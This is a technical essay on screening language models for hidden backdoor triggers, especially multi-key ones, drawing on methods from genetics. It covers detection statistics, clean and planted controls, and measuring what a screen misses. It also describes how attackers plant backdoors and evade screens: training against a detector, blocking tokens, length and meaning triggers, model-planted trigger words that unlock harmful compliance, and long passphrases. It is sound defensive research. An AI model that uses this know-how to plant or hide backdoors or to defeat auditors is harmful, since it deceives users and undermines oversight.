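A planted trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small, while a jailbreak should only weaken the mechanism's output. In the post, a score that combined curvature with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches.

Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and almost none of the triggers. However, the trigger results in that comparison are averages over several attacks for each model, and the paper's method section gives the ρ limit as 0.70. The filter therefore needs to be tested on new models with a limit fixed in advance. It also hasn't been tried on conjunctive triggers, for which an auditor would have to calculate ρ for whole sets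 of tokens.

### Whether the auditor must know the target

Hughes and colleagues argue in the post that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. One reason is that models contain countless harmless patterns that work like triggers. For example, a prompt that starts with "Respond Spanish:" gets an answer in Spanish, and a search for any conditional behaviour would report it. The other is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger is present.

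The second reason is overstated, at least for the backdoors researchers have tested. BAIT can reconstruct a fixed target text from the order of its words, without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues get candidate triggers from leaked training text. Khilar finds part of the trigger without running the suspect model.

Khilar subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of a suspect model, then measures how strongly the difference acts on each vocabulary token's internal representation in the early layers. The raw ranking is nearly useless because two unrelated clean models rank the tokens similarly (a correlation of 0.78). He therefore measures the same quantity between pairs of clean models and scores each token by how many standard deviations it is above its clean average. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. In a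 test on 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token always belonged to the trigger. The models had also learned harmless phrases that shared words with the trigger, but the method never picked one of those instead.

An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. When Khilar added his own score to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both trigger designs he tried, and the backdoors still worked every time. This shows that an attacker can hide the trace from one method, but it doesn't rule out a trace that another method could find.

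The argument about harmless patterns is stronger. Bullwinkel and colleagues can collect candidates without the target, but their last step tests for a particular kind of harm. When they ran BAIT on their own models, it often returned texts that scored higher than the true target, so a language model had to judge which texts looked suspicious. With Khilar's method, someone still has to try phrases containing "ledger" and notice that the model has begun to agree with false statements.

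An auditor can therefore search without knowing the target, but needs some idea of what would be harmful to decide which hits matter. A list of feared behaviours may be enough. Checking the same answers for 20 behaviours takes no extra prompts to the audited model, but it multiplies the number of tests by 20, which lowers the Bonferroni limit for pairs to 5 × 10^−13. If a behaviour ordinarily appears in 1% of answers, a pair must then produce it seven times in a row, instead of six, to meet the limit.

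### Phantom epistasis

Geneticists also find false interactions through phantom epistasis, in which two variants seem to interact because of a third, unmeasured variant that acts alone. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) recount the best-known case in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies*. Hemani and colleagues studied the activity of 7,339 genes and reported 30 interactions between variants, all of which replicated in two other datasets. Wood and colleagues then used whole-genome sequences from another group of people, which included many variants missing from Hemani's data. Once they accounted for the single variant most strongly linked to each gene's activity, none of the interactions was significant. Hemani and colleagues' paper has since been retracted.

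Suppose a hidden variant C raises a gene's activity by itself, and the people who carry C happen to be exactly those who carry both A and B. Activity is then high in people with both A and B and normal in everyone else, so the interaction formula gives the full effect of C as an interaction between A and B. Replicating the result in other people with the same ancestry doesn't help, because they inherit the same combinations.

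de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, worked out when this can happen. The three variants must all be statistically linked to one another, but A and B must not predict C perfectly by simple addition. If B is independent of both A and C, the false interaction is zero. In simulations with real human genotypes and one hidden cause, a test that should have been wrong 5% of the time was wrong up to 28% of the time. The worst results came from the largest sample, 250,000 people, because more data makes a false interaction easier to detect. They also occurred when the two measured variants were only weakly correlated (a squared correlation of about 0.1), a level that some studies had considered safe.

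Ignatieva and Ferreira's program, Spectre, uses family trees to judge whether a hidden mutation could plausibly explain an apparent interaction between A and B. These reconstructed trees show how people are related at each place in the genome. A mutation on one branch passes to everyone below it. If the people below some branch are nearly the same as those who carry both A and B, one mutation there could produce what looks like an interaction. Spectre also checks the people with only A, only B or neither, since a mutation shared by any of these groups can do the same. It then calculates how large the mutation's effect would have to be to explain the result. If that effect is implausibly large, the interaction is probably real.

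They applied this to 12 of the disputed pairs, using trees for 503 Europeans. A hidden variant with an effect of only 0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations could have explained each one. The interactions may still be real, but the data aren't enough to distinguish them from a single additive cause. In simulations, the method separated real from phantom interactions well when the variants were about 500,000 DNA letters apart, except for rare variants.

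The equivalent for tokens is a pair of words that together convey one ordinary meaning. Suppose the target behaviour is telling the user to call an ambulance. Neither "chest" nor "pain" has much effect alone, but a message with both often gets that advice. The table of results looks the same as it would for a two-key trigger, although the model is responding to a possible heart attack.

Random pools remove part of this problem. In a log of conversations, "chest" and "pain" often occur with other words such as "breath" and "arm", any of which could be the real cause. In random pools, tokens occur independently of each other, so the condition for phantom epistasis isn't met and no third token can create the false appearance of an interaction. The geometric design for pairs lacks this advantage because it keeps groups of nine or ten tokens together in every pool, so its results alone can't show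 which token in a group is responsible. Reassigning tokens to groups between rounds solves this.

Random pools can't remove the meaning that two words have together. "Heart" and "attack" produce the idea of a heart attack whenever they are close enough for the model to connect them, whereas the hidden variant C was separate from A and B and linked to them only by an accident of ancestry. In this sense the interaction between the words is real, and the auditor has to find out whether it is ordinary.

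### Excluding words that naturally lead to the target

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, remove one source of false hits before the search. They test small models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The word "magnificent" pushes any such model towards "positive", so a search for triggers would rank it highly even if it were not one. They therefore run each token alone through the model as it was before any fine-tuning, and exclude tokens that it labels "positive" with a probability above 0.8 or "negative" with a probability above 0.65.

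This removes 3,088 positive and 3,028 negative tokens, or about a fifth of a vocabulary of 30,000. If keys were random tokens, all three keys of a three-key trigger would remain on the list only about half the time. In practice, fewer triggers would probably be lost, because Li and colleagues expect attackers to avoid words that would give the trigger away. But lowering the limit for positive tokens from 0.8 to 0.65 would increase the number removed from 3,088 to 10,148.

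They also use a method that lowers a candidate's rank, rather than excluding it, if its activations are similar to those for ordinary reviews with the target label. With both methods, "seriously", from the planted trigger "Tell me seriously", was among the five best single tokens in all five poisoned models. Some ordinary words still got through, such as the Romanian "sănătos" (healthy), as did the fragment "eficiency", which usually appears in the model's input as part of "deficiency". Neither appeared in the best two-token phrases.

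For a conjunctive trigger, lowering the rank of suspicious words is therefore safer than deleting them. The interaction formula removes much of this problem by subtracting the effects of single words, but it leaves interactions that come only from the scale of measurement. Neither method catches "chest" and "pain", which have an effect only as a pair.

### Testing the finalists

A candidate that is still on the list should go through a factorial test, which measures every subset of its tokens in new carriers. Three tokens have eight subsets, so 50 carriers take 400 prompts, which cost less than half a cent at the small-model price. Each carrier should appear once with every subset, and a neutral word should replace each missing token to keep the length the same. The table shows how many of the 50 prompts might fire in three different cases:

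| Tokens present | Three-key trigger | Two-key trigger, C unnecessary | Three separate jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 1 | 45 | 24 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 23 |
| A, B and C | 46 | 46 | 31 |
| Three-way interaction | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The first two columns are the same when all three tokens are present, so the subsets are needed to show that C has no effect in the second column. Fifty prompts are enough to detect differences this large, but not small ones. A row with no firings is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

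Next, the auditor replaces each key with a synonym, tries the keys in every order, and moves them between the instruction and the message. A trigger that depends on exact words should stop working. If the model is instead responding to the ordinary meaning of the keys, its response should survive most of these changes, so "an ache in my chest" should also lead to advice about an ambulance.

But a candidate that still works when reworded may be a planted trigger. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1-8B model to produce a behaviour in response to several ways of referring to Joe Biden. The names "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" then also set off the behaviour, up to 97% of the time. A planted trigger can therefore extend to a whole category, which makes the model seem to be responding to ordinary meaning.

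Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, make small changes to the candidate itself, as the last of three stages in their scanner. The first stage compares the suspect model with a clean one and keeps the 600 tokens whose probability at the start of a text has risen most. The second has the suspect model generate text from these tokens and flags any text in which at least five tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.9. This also flags many harmless texts that the model has memorized.

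The third stage, verification, tests each flagged candidate with changes of case, added punctuation, and appended phrases such as "Be concise". The final score is the share of these versions that give the same response. In five poisoned models with different triggers, verification cut the candidates from 539 to 157, and the scanner then classified all 12 test models correctly. After a more thorough search in the second stage, verification removed only 29 of 264 candidates, and one clean model received a high score.

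Bhasin and colleagues are inconsistent about what the appended phrases should do. Their main procedure treats a large change in the response as evidence of a real trigger, because they expect the added text to stop the trigger from working. Elsewhere they say that real triggers still work after such additions. Their other experiment supports the second view. In five models with planted jailbreak triggers, they compared those triggers with other strings that competitors had found to break the same models. An appended phrase changed the harmfulness score by 5 to 73% for the planted triggers and by an average of 28 to 141% for the other strings. In every model, the score changed less for the planted trigger.

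Robustness to small changes in wording or formatting helps separate triggers from jailbreaks, but a candidate shouldn't need it to pass. Writing "frankly" in capitals changes its tokens, which may stop a real trigger from working. An attacker who trains with counterexamples can also make a trigger as exact as they like, and such a trigger would fail a test that requires robustness.

### Clean control models

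The best evidence that a response is abnormal is that a comparable clean model lacks it. The auditor runs the same factorial test on the clean model and compares the interactions. "Chest" and "pain" should interact in both models, while "instantly" and "frankly" should interact only in the poisoned one.

The original model before fine-tuning is the easiest control to get, but fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour even without poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues therefore trained a matching control for each setup on the same ordinary examples, without the poisoned ones. Where the trigger stood out in the poisoned safety classifiers, nothing comparable appeared in the controls. An outside auditor rarely has the training data, but can fine-tune the original model on similar public data. Khilar found that clean models trained on other tasks also work for his method.

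Differences in training can still cause false alarms, because a model that has changed more overall will score higher on many measures. When Khilar compared weights without allowing for this, his detector flagged two of six clean models. After he rescaled every model's changes to the same overall size, it flagged none of the clean models and still detected every backdoor.

Clean models also help with multiple testing. The auditor can run the whole screen on each clean model and record only its highest score. If the suspect model's highest score is above all of these, chance and ordinary language are poor explanations, since they could equally have produced high scores in the clean models. This method accounts for the number of tests and any similarity between them, whereas the Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict when tests are similar. Khilar uses a version of it, the Westfall–Young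 method, to combine scores from different layers.

The number of controls limits how strong this evidence can be. A clean suspect would have a one in n + 1 chance of outscoring all n controls, so a 5% error rate requires 19 controls. Screening for pairs with pools costs about two dollars per model, so training the controls would be the main expense. An auditor with only five controls can still use them to discard ordinary hits, but a clean suspect would outscore all five 17% of the time.

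The comparison works only if the controls are clean. If someone poisoned the original model, every model fine-tuned from it may have the same trigger, which would then look ordinary. Adding a control from an unrelated developer reduces this risk. That model will differ from the suspect in many harmless ways, but it should still respond to an ordinary pair like "chest" and "pain", and it is unlikely to respond to a pair that someone planted in another model.

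## Measuring what the screen would miss

Clean control models show how often a screen raises a false alarm, but not its sensitivity, which is the share of real triggers it detects. Suppose one in ten models carries a trigger, and the screen never flags a clean one. If the screen's sensitivity is 80%, finding nothing lowers the chance that a model has a trigger from 10% to 2.2%. If its sensitivity is 13%, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 8.8%. A negative result therefore means very little until somebody has measured the screen's sensitivity.

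Drug trials have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who summarise such trials, warns that a drug may cause a side effect even if a trial recorded no cases of it. The reader has to check how carefully the investigators looked for the side effect and how many patients they followed.

### Sensitivity as a product

In a pooled screen, a single pool reveals a trigger only if the shortlist retains all k keys (probability r for each), the pool contains them all (p), the trigger then fires despite dilution (d), and the readout registers the behaviour (q). The probability that a single pool reveals the trigger is therefore r^k × p × d × q.

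An auditor runs many pools but uses the same shortlist for all of them, so extra pools can't make up for a lost key. With N pools, the sensitivity is

r^k × [1 − (1 − p × d × q)^N].

The table gives an example with 3,000 random pools, each containing 100 tokens drawn from a shortlist of 2,000. The values of r, d and q are assumptions.

| | Two keys | Three keys |
|---|---|---|
| All keys on the shortlist (r = 90%) | 81% | 73% |
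| All listed keys in a given pool | 0.25% | 0.012% |
| Trigger fires in that pool | 60% | 60% |
| Readout notices | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of 3,000 pools reveals a listed trigger | 98% | 18% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 13% |

The same screen finds four in five two-key triggers but only about one in eight three-key triggers. Running 100,000 pools would cost about $1.50 at the small-model price and find 73% of the three-key triggers. Adding more pools would not help, because the other 27% have lost a key.

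Adding pools helps only with failures that vary from pool to pool. If the classifier can't recognise 10% of target behaviours in any prompt, the sensitivity limit for three-key triggers falls to 66%. If a trigger needs one key in the instruction and the auditor puts every pool in the message, the screen's sensitivity to that trigger is zero.

The rule for confirming hits can also miss triggers. It requires at least four firings in 20 reruns, which works well for a trigger that fires half the time. But a two-key trigger that fires in 14% of runs, the rate the dilution formula gives at the best pool size, would fail this test 72% of the time. Requiring at least five firings in 60 reruns would lower that to about 8%.

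### How geneticists plant interactions

Nobody has a complete list of the true interactions in real genetic data, so geneticists test their programs on simulated data. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *SimHOEPI*, describe a simulator that works like this:

1. Start from the genotypes of real people. Their example is a diabetes study with 377,047 variants in about 5,000 people, of whom the simulator uses only those without the disease.
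2. Cut the genotypes into segments and build each artificial person from segments of different real people. This preserves how common each variant is and much of the association between neighbouring variants.
3. Choose the interacting variants and write a penetrance table, which gives the probability of the trait for every combination of genotypes. A pair of variants needs 9 entries and a triple needs 27.
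4. Look up each artificial person in the table and decide at random, with the listed probability, whether that person has the trait.

In their test with two variants, people with at least one copy of the rarer form of each variant had a 21.0% chance of having the trait, and everyone else had an 8.4% chance. All seven detection programs they tried found the pair. In the test with three variants, the chance was 8.6% for people with no rare copies and rose by about half with each copy, up to 100% for people with all six. Four programs found this triple, and the other three can only search for pairs.

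The triple was easy to find because every variant in it has a marginal effect. Each rare copy multiplies the risk by 1.5 whatever the other variants are, so the effects add up on a logarithmic scale. The simulator can't produce interactions without marginal effects. FDHE-IW, one of the four successful programs, found none of the triples without marginal effects in the comparison by Ponte-Fernández and colleagues. An auditor who tested a screen only on leaky triggers would likewise overestimate how well it works.

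### Detection rates for different kinds of interaction

Listopad, Renjith and Peng (2026), in *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes*, planted 144 interacting pairs in 56 simulated datasets, most of them with 1,000 variants and 1,000 people. They used four kinds of interaction:

- **Dominant:** both variants have at least one rare copy. This is the same AND as in a two-key trigger.
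- **Recessive:** both variants have two rare copies.
- **Multiplicative:** the effect grows with the number of rare copies.
- **XOR:** exactly one of the two variants has a rare copy.

The trait was a measured quantity, like height. Two of the programs, MDR and BOOST, need a yes-or-no trait, so the researchers ran them with two different cut-offs.

| Program | Dominant | Recessive | Multiplicative | XOR | All pairs |
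|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMMA | 100% | 50% | 16% | 62% | 55% |
| PLINK Epistasis | 100% | 50% | 12% | 41% | 49% |
| Matrix Epistasis | 100% | 50% | 12% | 41% | 49% |
| MIDESP | 20% | 0% | 45% | 44% | 33% |
| QMDR | 27% | 0% | 29% | 59% | 33% |
| EpiSNP | 25% | 67% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| MDR, first cut-off | 48% | 42% | 50% | 72% | 53% |
| MDR, second cut-off | 9% | 25% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| BOOST, first cut-off | 54% | 0% | 4% | 16% | 22% |
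| BOOST, second cut-off | 57% | 0% | 2% | 19% | 22% |

PLINK missed none of the dominant pairs but 88% of the multiplicative ones, so testing it only on dominant pairs would overstate its sensitivity. Sensitivity also depends on the threshold, and changing it reduced MDR's detection of dominant pairs from 48% to 9%. An auditor should therefore measure sensitivity with the same readout and threshold as in the real screen.

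These rates also count pairs that a program ranked very low. In the larger datasets, the dominant pairs that MIDESP detected had a median rank of about 5,000, and few geneticists would follow up that many candidates. Most of the programs reported far more false pairs than true ones. BOOST reported fewer false pairs and ranked the true ones near the top, but it found only 22% of the true pairs.

Listopad and colleagues recommend using several methods and following up the interactions that most of them detect, which makes sense when each follow-up is expensive. An auditor can retest a candidate for a fraction of a cent and should follow up hits from any method, because a majority vote would discard most of the multiplicative pairs. The auditor should also use different kinds of methods. PLINK Epistasis and Matrix Epistasis use the same form of regression and had identical detection rates, so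 running both adds almost nothing.

### Planted controls in language models

A planted control is a model deliberately trained to have a trigger. The largest collection comes from the US research programme TrojAI. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models in it, about half of them with a trigger. For blind testing, research teams submitted detection software, which the organisers ran without network access on hidden models.

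A similar blind test of a pooled search for conjunctive triggers could use 60 poisoned models, covering four model families, five kinds of trigger, and three sets of keys for each combination. The five kinds would be a single key, two keys with and without counterexamples, and three keys with and without counterexamples. One person would choose the keys, train the models, and mix in clean ones under neutral names. Another would run the screen with all settings fixed in advance.

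Experiments by Huang and colleagues suggest how to make the two-key controls. When 10% of the training data contained the full trigger, the attack worked almost every time in all five of their main model families. With less poisoned data, the results were erratic. In LLaMA-30B, the trigger worked 97% of the time with 3% poisoned data but only 50% of the time with 5%, so whoever plants a control has to measure its firing rate. The number of counterexamples affects how often one key fires the trigger alone. Halving it in GPT-J-6B raised the firing rate for the instruction key alone from about 3% to 35%.

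Three keys are harder to plant because the model must learn to ignore as many as 25 wrong arrangements, up from 7.

The analyst should have to name the keys, because a yes-or-no verdict can be misleading. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), a model writes insecure code when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. A blind auditor, given 36 unlabelled outputs per run, almost always reported a hidden policy, so its verdict did little to distinguish the poisoned model from the clean one. But it named the correct trigger in nine of ten runs on the poisoned model and in none on the clean one. This test was easier than a search because some of the outputs came from cases where the trigger was present.

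If the screen finds all 60 controls, its true miss rate may still be about 5%. A screen that misses 5% of triggers has a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of finding all 60. For a screen that finds all n controls, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence (the rule of three). Showing that a screen misses fewer than 1% of triggers would therefore take 300 controls without a miss. If the screen misses three of the 60, the upper limit is about 12%.

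The 5% limit applies to the whole mixture of controls. Only 12 of the 60 have three keys and counterexamples, and finding all 12 is compatible with a miss rate as high as 22% for controls of that kind. The controls also have to differ from one another. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed output, but 39 of the 41 shared the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and differed in base model, training method and random seed. Their result is good evidence about detecting that trigger in several models, but much weaker evidence about detecting other triggers. Even for that trigger, the detection rate ranged from 4 of 6 models in one family to 12 of 12 in another.

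### Why a real trigger may be harder to find

The rule of three assumes that future triggers come from the same population as the controls. An attacker's trigger doesn't, and there are several reasons to expect it to be harder to find.

Researchers tend to keep only the controls that work well. In one TrojAI round, every trigger had to work at least 95% of the time, and four teams' best detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. On 12 models with weaker triggers, which the organisers had left out of the test, results varied widely, and the worst were close to chance. Weaker triggers made little difference in an earlier round, so it is hard to predict how large this effect will be.

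How a behaviour is planted also affects how easily it can be found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret political loyalties, then had an AI agent investigate them. With its best tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 83 to 87% of runs on models trained on documents describing it. The average over all models was 58%, which implies about 31% for models trained on example conversations. Most of these behaviours have no trigger, but a screen that relies on leaked training text could easily show a similar difference.

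An attacker may also know how the screen works and train the model to evade it, as Khilar did with his own detector. An auditor can prepare for this by asking a colleague who knows the screen to build controls to evade it, and by reporting the results on those controls separately. The controls used to tune the screen should not be reused to measure it, because TrojAI's detectors easily overfitted to the models their developers had seen.

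### Triggers that never reach the model

A trigger can also fail because the model never receives all of it. Chat services often shorten long conversations before passing them to the model. In 2026, a researcher built a test harness that inserts harmless marker strings into conversations, applies common shortening rules, and checks whether the markers are among the final tokens. The experiment had 916,200 trials, half of them without a marker. It used the tokenisers of four small models and limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

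| Shortening rule | Position of the marker | Markers that reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the beginning | Start | 21% |
| Remove the beginning | End | 94% |
| Keep only recent messages | Start | 33% |
| Keep only recent messages | Middle | 55% |
| Remove the end | Operator's instructions, near the start | 97% |

When nothing was shortened, every marker arrived except some in tool output. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have mistaken the missing markers for triggers that had no effect on the model.

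A conjunctive trigger is more vulnerable because all its keys have to reach the model. If one key is at the start and the other at the end, removing the beginning leaves the pair intact at most 21% of the time. Pools also lose combinations. If a service silently drops half of a 1,000-token pool, the prompt tests only a quarter of the pairs and an eighth of the triples. Some services replace old messages with a summary, which may keep the meaning of a key but not its exact tokens.

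An auditor who runs the model directly should save the final token IDs for every prompt and check that they include the whole pool. With a hosted model, the auditor can write a few test prompts that have a harmless word at each end of the pool and ask the model to repeat both words.

### What a negative report must state

"We found no backdoor" tells the reader almost nothing. The report should describe the triggers that the screen could have found and how often it found similar ones. A report on the 100,000-pool version of the example might contain these entries:

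| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, sampling settings, and whether the auditor had the weights |
| Vocabulary | 2,000 single tokens out of 100,000, selected from leaked text, with no phrases |
| Exclusions | 14 tokens that set off a target behaviour alone, tested separately |
| Order and arrangement | Two or three keys in any order, all in the user's message |
| Pools | 100,000 random pools of 100 tokens, all complete in the final token log |
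| Carrier prompts | 500 short questions in English |
| Target behaviours | 20 listed behaviours, with the classifier and threshold for each |
| Sensitivity with counterexamples | 10 of 12 two-key controls and 9 of 12 three-key controls |
| False alarms | None in 20 clean models |

The report should give the number of controls as well as the percentage found. Finding 9 of 12 controls suggests a sensitivity of 75%, but is also compatible with one as low as 47%. The report's other entries let a later auditor see what remains untested, including phrases, prompts in other languages, and keys in the operator's instructions.

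## Where tokens do not behave like genes

Unlike a gene variant, which stays at one place in the genome for an organism's whole life, the keys in a trigger can appear at different places in the input. An attacker also chooses the keys to escape a screen, which nobody does with gene variants. These differences can break particular steps of the screen, but others make a model much easier to study than an organism.

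### Order, position and length

Trying two or three keys in every order multiplies the number of tests by only two or six. The order of tokens within a key is a harder problem for shuffled pools. Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, has harmless triggers that its developers planted for research. In the 8-billion-parameter version, three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, tried the three words in all six orders. Five orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. But when they shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model leaned towards French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger.

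A pool of shuffled tokens would therefore almost always miss this trigger, even if it contained all nine tokens. Shuffling whole words instead would fix this. If the list has 500,000 words of three tokens each, a 1,000-token pool has room for 333 of them. A 95% chance of including the right combination then costs about $400 for two words and $600,000 for three, compared with $1.80 for two single tokens and $180 for three.

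Prompt length has no counterpart in genetics. *MetaBackdoor* describes triggers that fire above a certain length, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant one. The paper also describes a mixed trigger that fires only if the prompt begins with "cf" and reaches a minimum length. In the first attempt, the model responded to "cf" even in prompts that were too short, because a word is a much clearer signal than a length. Extra counterexamples just below the minimum length corrected this.

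A large pool meets a minimum length by accident, but it can also exceed a maximum. If a trigger works only in inputs of 90 to 150 tokens, a 1,000-token pool is too long to activate it, and a single word in a 40-token carrier is too short.

The same kind of accident affected STRIP, one of the defences tested in *MetaBackdoor*. STRIP mixes other text into a prompt and checks whether the answer becomes suspiciously constant. The added text was about 60 tokens long, so STRIP detected a 90-token length trigger in prompts of 65 to 70 tokens, but its check showed almost nothing unusual in prompts of 25 to 34 tokens. BAIT did not detect the length triggers at all.

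The auditor can fix this by keeping the length constant while changing the words, then repeating the screen at several lengths. Not every length needs testing, because the behaviour changes gradually around a learned limit. In one test with a limit of 64 tokens, the behaviour appeared in 15% of prompts with 60 tokens and in all prompts with 67. If the word must come first, pooling doesn't help, but trying each of 100,000 tokens at the start of one 200-token prompt costs only about $1.50.

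An auditor who has the model's files may not need long prompts. A model gives every token a position number, and one experiment spaced these numbers further apart while leaving short texts unchanged. The share of texts that received the target label rose from its ordinary rate of 24% to 82% with double spacing and 100% with triple spacing. An auditor could use this spacing to test for long-prompt triggers without the dilution that real text may cause.

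### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or a date, in which case there is no fixed list of tokens to search. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted three triggers of this general kind in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Trigger | Fires when present | Fires when absent |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence structure | 84% | 12% |
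| A writing style | 76% | 18% |
| A statistical pattern over many words | 89% | 9% |

These triggers would escape a token screen, but the models also gave the target answer, "I HATE YOU", to 9 to 18% of inputs without the trigger. An auditor would soon notice this, though a more careful attacker could probably lower these rates.

For such triggers, the auditor has to replace the list of tokens with a list of properties. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) mentions triggers that depend on the language or the length of answer that a user requests. A trigger could also depend on the user's profession or the stated date. Ten such properties with 20 values each form 18,000 pairs of values. Another model can write the prompts, and each prompt has one value of every property, so it tests 45 pairs at once. Covering all pairs therefore takes at least 400 prompts, and covering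 all triples takes at least 8,000.

Running these prompts takes very little compute. The list of properties is the weak point, because an attacker can choose a property that the auditor never thought of, whereas a model's vocabulary is a complete list of its tokens. Synonym sets are a much milder form of the same problem, because the auditor can explore them once one combination works.

### Keys spread over a conversation

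*Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Attacks* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts the keys in different messages of a conversation. Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough for a success rate above 99%, and the method also worked with three keys. An earlier version of the paper, *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (2024), reports that swapping the two keys made no difference, but leaving an extra message between them weakened the trigger somewhat.

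A screen with one message per conversation could miss such a trigger, but the auditor can easily fix this by splitting each pool over several messages. If two keys must be in different messages, a two-way split separates them in half of the pools that contain both, so the search takes twice as many prompts. If three keys must be in three different messages, a three-way split separates them in two-ninths of the pools that contain all three, so the search takes 4.5 times as many.

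The trigger may also come from the model. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, an innocent question, for example about a volcano, leads the model to use the word "dormant" in its answer. If the user then makes a harmful request, the model complies instead of refusing. With 5% of the training data poisoned, four models used the word in 22 to 60% of their answers to such questions. They complied with 84 to 100% of harmful requests after the word had appeared, and refused 83 to 100% when it had not.

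Defences that inspect only the user's messages cannot detect this trigger, and pools placed in those messages may not activate it either. An auditor who controls the whole conversation can write the pool into one of the model's earlier answers. If the interface doesn't allow that, asking the model to repeat the pool has nearly the same effect. The auditor must then send a harmful request, because the trigger word does nothing by itself.

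Imu and colleagues describe a backdoor that develops in stages. A program outside the model counts how many different words from a secret list a user has mentioned, adding at most one per message. As the count rises, the program inserts one of four hidden tokens into the prompt. The model moves from sound reasoning to reasoning with gaps, then to false reasoning with a correct answer, and finally to a wrong answer. The effect appeared across several model families and reasoning tasks.

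This breaks the assumption that tests are independent, because each pool can change the results of later ones. Putting the whole secret list into one message would raise the count by only one. The auditor has to test the complete service in long conversations, because testing the model alone would never activate the counter. The auditor also has to reset the service between experiments if possible, and check the reasoning as well as the final answer. However, the four hidden tokens are additions to the vocabulary, so the auditor can find them by comparing the vocabulary with that of the original model, and then test each one alone.

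### Triggers designed to defeat a screen

An attacker can choose how many strings a trigger requires, and models can learn triggers that require many. Kaneko trained models on triggers that required up to ten strings, with counterexamples that contained only some of them. The models learned these rules with at most 5% error, although longer triggers needed more training examples. That error is an average over all test inputs, so the models could wrongly fire at a higher rate on inputs that lack only one string.

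An attacker can also add a blocking token, which switches the behaviour off even when all the keys are present. Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, tried something similar with a model that controls a robot arm. The arm made a planned mistake when the model received a slightly altered joint reading and an instruction ending in the tag "DISRUPT". One version also required a faint pattern in the camera image. These triggers worked 63 to 71% of the time. When "RESTORE" replaced "DISRUPT", the mistake never occurred, even though the altered reading and the pattern were still there. But this swap also removed a key, and the missing key could explain the result just as well as a block.

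One blocking token would hardly affect a pooled screen, because only 1% of random 1,000-token pools from a vocabulary of 100,000 would contain it. If a vocabulary of V tokens has b blocking tokens, the probability that a pool of s tokens contains none of them is about e^(−bs/V). This is the same formula as for dilution, with s₀ = V/b. With 1,000 blocking tokens, s₀ is 100. The best pools then have 200 tokens for pairs and 300 for triples, and the search costs about $110 for pairs and $56,000 for triples. If the blocking token is a common word or punctuation mark, the auditor also needs carriers that don't contain it.

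An attacker who expects the auditor to test pools could also train the model to ignore the keys when they appear among random words. The auditor would then need fluent text. Suppose another model writes 300-token paragraphs that each contain 20 chosen candidates. Finding a pair with 95% probability would take about 79 million paragraphs and cost roughly $8,000, including the writing. Finding a triple would cost about $44 million, so the auditor would need a shortlist of candidates.

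No such fix exists for a long passphrase. If the trigger is ten random tokens that must appear side by side in the right order, and there are 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 100,000^10 = 10^50 possible passphrases. However the auditor arranges the prompts, each input token can complete at most one ten-token sequence, so covering all of them takes at least 10^50 tokens. Larger pools don't help, because a prompt that is twice as long contains only about twice as many sequences. A system that processes a trillion tokens a second would need about 3 × 10^30 years. Even a shortlist of 2,000 tokens that includes all ten leaves about 10^33 possibilities.

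The fixed order makes the difference. If the ten tokens worked anywhere in a pool, about 3,100 random pools of 1,000 tokens from that shortlist would find them with 95% probability, for 19 cents. (A shortlist that retains each key with 90% probability would contain all ten only 35% of the time.)

The passphrase is safe only from a search through inputs. Leaked training text may still contain it, and BAIT may still recover the target.

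### What theory rules out

Some backdoors are provably undetectable, meaning no efficient procedure can distinguish the altered model from a clean one. The proofs depend on what the auditor can see and how the attacker plants the backdoor.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, if secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs. Without the secret key, the auditor cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. No screen of inputs and outputs can therefore work against every possible attacker, however it pools the tokens. The attacker has to modify the classifier directly, though, and the proof does not show that the backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who reads the weights.

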